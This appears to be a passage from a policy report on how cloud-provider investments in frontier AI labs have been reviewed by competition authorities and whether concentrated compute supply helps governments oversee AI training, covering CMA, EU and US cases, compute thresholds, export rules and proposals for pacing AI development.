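| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, through hiring | Yes | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | No | Outside merger law |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Left undecided | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, but not newly acquired | Left undecided | Outside merger law |

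Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the size thresholds for a review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). At the time, a review required the target to have more than £70 million of UK sales, or the two companies together to supply at least 25% of some product or service, with the deal increasing that share. According to *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK sales were too low and the CMA could find no product or service for which the two companies reached 25%. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

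The CMA did decide that question for Google, in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had non-voting shares and no board seat. A side letter, first signed in October 2022, entitled it to consult with Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. The companies' internal documents showed frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. Having several providers thus helped Anthropic stay independent, both in practice and in the regulator's view.

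Inflection was the smallest target and the only one to get a full review. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff and licensed its technology. The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, so hiring the team can amount to a merger. The CMA also had to find that the deal met a 25% share test. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's product because Microsoft had held influence over OpenAI since 2019, and so found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites. Inflection contributed between zero and five percentage points of that share.

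The CMA could therefore use Microsoft's influence over OpenAI as grounds to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a minor chatbot company, although it was too late to review how Microsoft had acquired that influence. It cleared the deal because few people used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and competitors could easily copy its features.

The CMA's size test would be a smaller obstacle now. Since January 2025 the threshold has been £100 million of UK sales, and Anthropic's UK sales would have passed that in the first half of 2026 alone if Britain accounted for 1% of its revenue. The CMA can also now review a deal when one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK sales, and the other has some link to Britain. It would still need to show that an investor had newly gained influence.

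### Germany and the European Union

Germany's Bundeskartellamt had earlier reached much the same position on OpenAI as the CMA. On 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it announced in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence in 2019, or by 2021 at the latest. But OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany until 2023, and by then Microsoft's influence was no longer growing in a way that counted for merger control. The authority said it would look again if that influence increased.

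Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff raised a similar problem. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the Bundeskartellamt called the deal a de facto takeover worth more than €400 million, enough to meet the value threshold in German law. It still couldn't review the deal, because Pi had too few German users. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, has since proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a company's potential future business in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr. The second change would matter more for AI labs, since their early backers invest in expectation of future sales. It would also make the rules less predictable, because companies would have to guess how an authority would judge a start-up's prospects.

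The European Commission said in January 2024 it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, said Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, but "the story is not over", according to The Decoder. The Commission turned to antitrust law, which covers abuse by dominant companies and doesn't require a merger. It sent Microsoft and OpenAI more questions to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses could have a negative effect on competitors", according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

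The Commission also lost the ability to review the Inflection deal. Seven member states had asked it to take the case, but on 3 September 2024 the EU's top court ruled that a country can't refer a merger that its own law doesn't allow it to review. All seven withdrew their requests, and the European Commission (2024) closed the matter. Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission still regarded the deal as a merger. The Dutch authority, ACM, was one of the seven and has asked for the power to examine deals below its thresholds.

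### The United States

The FTC studied the three cloud partnerships under its power to gather information for general research, not as an enforcement case, so its January 2025 report ended with questions and no orders. The questions included how cloud companies share information between their investment, cloud and AI teams, and whether they steer customers to their own models.

The two Republican commissioners who objected to the report's part on competition had other priorities. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which Ferguson joined, suggested studying whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech, a very different concern from switching costs. Ferguson became chairman three days later, so the statement was a fair guide to the agency's new priorities.

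The FTC kept one relevant inquiry open. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the agency had begun a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licences and AI. The investigation continued under Ferguson.

The Justice Department made the most direct attempt to break a tie between a lab and its supplier, in its internet search case against Google. Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. That November, the department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department feared that Google would use those stakes to control the products most likely to replace search.

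Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money and would help its larger rivals. In March 2025 the department dropped the idea, saying that a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences in a changing industry. It asked instead that Google give notice of new AI investments. Mehta's September 2025 remedy let Google keep both Chrome and its Anthropic shares. It banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini assistant, and required Google to share some search data with competitors.

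A forced sale in 2025 would have brought Google far less than the $147 billion its stake was worth in November 2026, and would have kept it from investing another $10 billion before then. Anthropic could probably have found other shareholders, given how quickly its revenue was growing, but it is less clear that Google would have promised so many TPUs to a lab it didn't partly own.

### Cloud markets and the cost of moving data

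Authorities have done more about cloud computing in general than about AI partnerships. The CMA finished a long investigation of the British cloud market in July 2025. DCD, a data-centre news site, reported the verdict in *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. The CMA recommended considering whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", a designation that lets it write specific rules for a powerful technology company.

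On 16 October 2026 the CMA said that AWS and Microsoft had cut their fees for switching but needed to do more, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the remaining problems include the difficulty of using several clouds at once. Computer Weekly's opinion article *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* argues that only enforceable commitments will work, because large technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions.

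The same day, in its *Proposed decision* (2026), the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. It published the outcome of the consultation on 2 December. Rules for that software could affect how Microsoft bundles AI assistants with its office programs, but they wouldn't change a lab's contract for computing.

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should have the extra duties that the Digital Markets Act places on "gatekeeper" platforms. Google then withdrew its complaint alleging that Microsoft's Windows Server licences favoured Azure over other clouds, according to ITdaily's *Google withdraws antitrust complaint against Microsoft as EU takes up the case*. The EU's Data Act already limits what providers can charge departing customers to the cost of the move, and it bans those charges from 12 January 2027.

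Data-transfer fees matter to ordinary businesses but hardly at all to a frontier lab. At an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, moving ten petabytes, a very large store of data, would cost $500,000. The lab in the earlier switching example owed its provider $1.5 billion for leaving early, which is 3,000 times as much. The Data Act removes data-transfer fees but does not ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the largest part of a lab's switching cost remains.

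### Did inaction let the ties harden?

In January 2024, civil society groups urged the European Commission to investigate Microsoft's latest investment in OpenAI, to prevent large technology companies from gaining a monopoly on AI development (ARTICLE 19, *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry*, 2024). The warning came in time for the Commission to act, and the groups' case is strongest on sales. Azure remained the only cloud selling OpenAI's API until April 2026. An order ending that restriction in 2024 would have let OpenAI reach Amazon's and Google's customers much sooner, while Microsoft kept its stake and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

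Defenders answer that the deals created competition. Microsoft said that its partnership had "fostered more AI innovation and competition", according to Fortune. CCIA (2024), a technology industry group, told the CMA that Amazon and Anthropic could not plausibly have a 25% share of a field with over 300 competitors. The labs' history is better evidence than that count, because hardly any of those competitors could train a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic both became serious rivals to Google with cloud companies' money, and OpenAI might not have kept up without it. This defence is weaker for Google's stake in Anthropic, since Google was buying part of a competitor.

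Defenders also say the market loosened the terms by itself. Two of the three revisions to Microsoft's contract came after the CMA closed its case, so OpenAI's need for computing explains them much better than fear of that review. Regulators may have had some effect earlier. While the CMA was still investigating, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 and its full exclusivity in January 2025, and the CMA counted both changes in Microsoft's favour.

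On this evidence, blocking the investments would have been a mistake, because it would have cut off the labs' funding to solve a problem that lay mostly in a few contract terms. The Commission's questions about exclusivity were a better approach, since antitrust law lets an authority remove one clause and leave the rest of a deal alone. But Microsoft gave up the last of its exclusivity nearly two years after Vestager raised the issue, and did so to settle a commercial dispute over Amazon's $50 billion.

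## Does dependence on a few suppliers make frontier AI easier to govern?

Because a few companies supply most of the compute, a government can easily find out who is training frontier models, and can fairly easily keep chips from companies that don't have them yet. Concentrated supply helps much less with supervising the labs that already lead, because they spread their work over several clouds, and the providers that could stop them own large stakes in those labs or earn much of their AI revenue from them.

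### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because chips are physical goods that must be made, shipped and powered, whereas a training method or finished model can be copied and sent anywhere. A large training run is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them. Regulators can also count chips and the operations they perform, and only a few firms design advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits.

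Sastry and colleagues think a government could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce its rules. Some of their proposals are mostly paperwork, such as reports from cloud providers on large training runs or an international register of AI chips. More ambitious ones include chips that a regulator could restrict remotely, or that would carry out a risky training run only if several parties agreed. The group disagreed about which of these would be desirable and said some still need fundamental research. Several members, including the lead author, worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

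The most developed proposal for cloud companies is based on the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who their clients are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require the same of companies that rent out AI chips. The government would set a threshold in total computing operations, and providers would have to verify and keep records on any customer that crossed it. Providers would also report customers that matched a high-risk profile, and the government could tell them to refuse those customers service. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

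Egan and Heim pointed out that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them. The United States cannot recall a chip after exporting it, or decide what its owner does with it, but a provider can shut off a rented chip at any time. They therefore thought it was in America's interest for AI developers to keep renting from American clouds instead of buying their own hardware. On this view, the labs' dependence on cloud companies is useful to the public, whatever its disadvantages for the labs.

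### Can a provider see what a lab is training?

A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them, and it can easily convert this to operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 28 million chip-hours at the chip's theoretical speed, or about 70 million at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

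A cloud provider would notice if a start-up used enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations, but the same run would barely change Anthropic's total usage. Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, which would buy nearly 20 billion chip-hours at an illustrative price of $2 each. The run would use less than half of 1% of those. Every frontier lab would be over the threshold all the time, so customer checks would mostly give the government names it already knew. The checks would be more useful for finding unknown companies.

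To recognise a particular training run, the provider would have to look at how its chips are used. Training keeps a large block of linked chips busy for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls with the time of day. But once a model has learned to predict text, labs now train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as writing code and is rewarded when it succeeds. Producing those attempts is inference, the same process used to answer customers, so the two can look much alike to a provider.

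A lab can run different stages of training on different clouds. Suppose it uses 6 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model at Amazon and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning at Google. The total is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither provider has seen a run that large. Egan and Heim expected this kind of evasion and said that providers would have to cooperate to prevent it. They also asked the government to explain what competitors may tell each other under US antitrust law. That question is harder now that the main providers own shares in the labs and compete with them. Google and Amazon could learn a lot about Anthropic's plans by pooling its usage data. It would be safer for each to report to a government agency, which could add up the totals.

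Some frontier developers have no outside compute provider to monitor them. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, and SpaceX owns the Colossus cluster, which it both uses and rents out. Egan and Heim suggested that large companies using their own chips might have to keep the same records as cloud providers, but those companies would then be reporting on themselves.

Labs know far more than their providers do about how their compute is used. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each lab log all of its computing by type of work and publish the totals. In their example, a lab that is slowing down spends 20% of its compute on making models more capable, compared with 66% for a lab that is not. They acknowledge that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would have strong reasons to disguise one kind of work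 as another. With extra auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a similar breakdown. Outside evaluators working inside the company are to monitor it.

Cloud bills could strengthen this kind of audit. If a lab logged 15 billion chip-hours and its suppliers had charged it for 20 billion, an inspector would know that the log was incomplete. The bills would not show whether the lab had labelled its work honestly, so the inspector would still need access to the lab.

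### Can a provider cut a lab off?

A provider is technically able to cut off a lab's access to its chips at once, but its legal right to do so depends on the contract. SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic for any reason on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google or Amazon may or may not be able to refuse service because they thought a model was dangerous, since the relevant terms are not fully public, and a provider that was wrong could face an enormous claim for damages. A government order would normally protect it from that claim, so any dependable power to cut off a lab has to come from the law.

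A cloud provider can close a lab's account more easily than it can stop a single training run. The lab decides how to use its chips, so if the provider took away a fifth of them, the lab could continue the run and make its customers wait. To be sure of stopping the run, the provider would have to withdraw all the chips, which would also cut off the businesses that rely on the lab's existing models.

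Anthropic also buys computing from several suppliers, so if one refused to serve it, it would still have the others. During a shortage, though, it could not quickly replace a large supplier, so losing one would slow it down. A government that wanted to halt its training would have to get Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies to act together. When Microsoft had exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing, a government could have halted OpenAI's training by ordering Microsoft alone to stop supplying it.

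Chip makers can also constrain a lab, but more slowly. Nvidia cannot easily disable chips it has already delivered, but a lab that received no new ones would fall behind as its rivals installed faster chips. Cutting off supply would take a year or two to have much effect, too slow to stop a model already in training.

### Would a provider want to?

A provider that reports a lab to the authorities may damage its own investment. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the November 2026 offer price. If a warning from Amazon led to an investigation that took 10% off Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares, plus any lost cloud revenue. Microsoft and SpaceX each depend heavily on one lab for revenue, whereas a bank has thousands of customers and can lose almost any one of them without much harm.

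The conflict can also push a provider the other way, because the big cloud companies compete with the labs and might welcome a safety concern that delayed a rival's launch. A regulator would have to consider both motives whenever a provider reported something or failed to.

The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and Microsoft offered to hire the company's staff, which made it much harder for the board to stand by its decision. The episode shows that a supplier with a large stake may use its compute to help a lab's leaders against the people meant to supervise them. The directors had not said they were stopping a dangerous model, so it is unclear from this episode what Microsoft would do in that case.

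Like cloud providers, banks have profitable clients they would rather not report, so governments punish banks that fail to report them. Cloud providers would need a similar duty to report, with clear triggers and penalties. They are well placed to keep records and carry out orders, but nobody should rely on them to judge whether a model is too dangerous to train.

### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

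The strongest existing control on cloud access is a US rule on foreign customers that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the rule, which it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its export restrictions (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Those companies include subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them in this way.

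"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, just over a third as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. At their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. The limit therefore covers clusters much smaller than a frontier lab would want.

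The rule partly deals with work spread over several sites by counting data centres together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as one system. But a Chinese lab that rented 500 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies might still stay below the limit at every one. It couldn't train one large model efficiently that way, but it could run experiments and serve customers.

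A data centre already providing this much compute has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The penalty therefore depends on the operator needing more chips. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the limit. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. It also added licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to prevent smuggling.

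BIS had already made customer checks a condition of some chip sales. In January 2026 it began reviewing licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the requirements. Exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. These rules show that a government can use dependence on a few chip suppliers to regulate the cloud companies that buy from them. So far, though, the United States has used this power to keep foreign companies out, and the rules do nothing to supervise OpenAI or Anthropic.

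### Thresholds, and the models below them

Laws that apply to the leading labs often use a model's training compute to decide whether it needs oversight. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same threshold. Developers above it must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, though it can argue that the model is an exception.

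Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. A compute trigger works only if compute predicts capability, and on 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave reasons to doubt that it does. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

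McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has been proposing 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, though a lower threshold would also cover smaller rivals with less revenue to pay for compliance.

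The disclosure worried people who want international agreements on AI, since many proposed agreements rely on inspectors finding large clusters. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) warned in *backslashN's Shortform* that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's most capable models had probably used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also guessed that new training methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective.

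If that threefold gain happened every year, a threshold would quickly become outdated. A lab could match an old 3 × 10^26 model with 10^26 operations after one year, and with about 3 × 10^25 after two. Cutting the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would make up for about two years of such progress. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to reassess its threshold periodically. Sastry and colleagues suggested the same for compute controls in general. They also listed a limit of the whole approach, which is that some narrow models are dangerous without much compute.

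A regulator could also measure the lab's total research compute instead of each model's. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. Under this formula, a lab that halved its research compute and kept its researchers would progress 27% more slowly. Halving its rate of progress would require a 79% cut in research compute. Cutting the share for capabilities from 66% to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow progress by about 42%. The exponents are one modeller's estimate, but with similar exponents, restricting a lab's compute would slow its progress, though a moderate slowdown would require a large cut.

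A lab is a better target for regulation than a single training run. A run can fall below a compute threshold as methods improve, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute is easy to identify.

### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to regulate the labs directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

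Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier for research on better models, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is also the best argument for a law, because a lab that waits alone gives up part of its lead, while a rule that binds every lab affects their relative positions much less.

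The government could block a training run this way without help from cloud providers. It would learn about the run from the lab's risk assessment and from evaluators inside the lab, and would give its order to the lab. It would need the providers if the lab disobeyed, or if a company hid its work and never submitted an assessment. Used this way, control over compute backs up ordinary regulation, and the provider doesn't have to decide whether its largest customer is behaving dangerously.

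None of these proposals is law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says they have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled but that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have joined calls for a bill. A bill could still meet resistance from the White House. Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would leave California free to lower its own threshold.

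### Before and after the contracts are signed

A condition costs a company least before it has spent money on the assumption that the condition won't exist. The existing and proposed levers differ a good deal in this respect:

| Lever | When it takes effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Before chips arrive | In force for China and several other countries |
| Reporting or suspension terms in new compute contracts | Before the lab commits its spending | Required only for some licensed chip exports |
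| Public compute | Before researchers come to depend on a company | Governments subsidise some access |
| Compute threshold | When a developer plans or completes a large run | In force in California and the EU |
| Power to block training | Before or during a run | Proposed by Amodei |
| Forced sale of shares | After the investment | US Justice Department dropped its request in 2025 |

BIS's treatment of data centres shows how much harder it is to act once services are already running. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that companies needed a licence to send new advanced chips to Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world, but told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop existing operations. Six months later it restricted existing services too, and had to allow a 90-day transition.

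Much of the computing that frontier labs will use this decade is already under contract, so a condition that covered only new contracts would miss it. But the parties keep renegotiating their deals, as Microsoft and OpenAI did three times in 15 months. A law could require reporting and suspension terms in any new or amended contract above a certain size. At that rate of renegotiation, it would cover most of the large agreements within a few years. Chips also need replacing roughly every five years, which gives regulators another chance to set conditions. Buildings and power agreements last much longer, so conditions on those matter most at the start.

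Public compute is the other tool that works early. A government that owns a cluster needs no one's permission to decide who uses it. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that universities need enough independent capacity to check companies' claims, because cloud credits can steer research towards topics that suit the provider. This is a good argument for public clusters even if they never produce a frontier model.

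Anthropic's disclosure makes public compute look more capable than it did before. A government could buy about 28,500 H100s for $1 billion, at roughly $35,000 each, not counting buildings and networks. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. So for a few billion dollars, a government could afford a run as large as those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It would not get the same models, because their efficiency comes from secret methods that the labs developed in experiments using far more compute than the final runs. But a public cluster of that size could test frontier models thoroughly and train respectable ones for research.

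### Many suppliers or few?

Competition policy and oversight seem to conflict over how many cloud suppliers there should be. A lab with several possible suppliers can refuse bad terms, but a regulator can watch two clouds more easily than twenty. Each additional provider is also another place to hide a training run. A small cloud company with large debts may be the least willing to turn away a customer, so a competitive market could reward the providers that scrutinize their customers least.

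Advocates of competition make a good case that oversight does not require a concentrated cloud market. Chipmaking is the part of the supply chain that makes oversight possible, and it would still depend on TSMC however many cloud companies there were. A regulator that registered large shipments of chips would know where the big clusters were, whoever rented them out, and could apply the same checks to every provider. Marciniak adds that a choice of many models can be deceptive if they all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, whose terms of service then work like rules that nobody voted for. Very large providers can also resist a regulator more easily than small ones.

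People who put oversight first can reply that registering chips is still an idea, while three or four large clouds already have the records, lawyers and security staff to comply with a rule. If governments broke up the concentrated market before the replacement system worked, they would lose some control for several years while AI is improving fast. People who put oversight first can also point out that concentration doesn't have to mean private power. Governments have long let a single company run an electricity grid while regulating its prices and whom it must serve.

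A government could misuse the control over AI labs that supplier concentration gives it. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from them. An agency that can cut off any lab's compute could do so to a lab whose chatbot criticised the president. Courts and clear legal limits on the agency would protect a lab against this, but having several suppliers would not, since they would all have to obey the same order.

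Oversight and competition conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can separate the concentration of computing power from the other terms of the deals between labs and cloud companies. Oversight is easier when only a few places can host large clusters. It gains nothing from providers owning shares in the labs or from clauses that stop a lab using other clouds, and the shares give providers a reason not to report problems. A government could therefore leave the cloud market as it is and require any provider with a large stake in a lab to have an independent auditor report that lab's usage. This would cost the provider very little and would not force Amazon or Google to sell anything.
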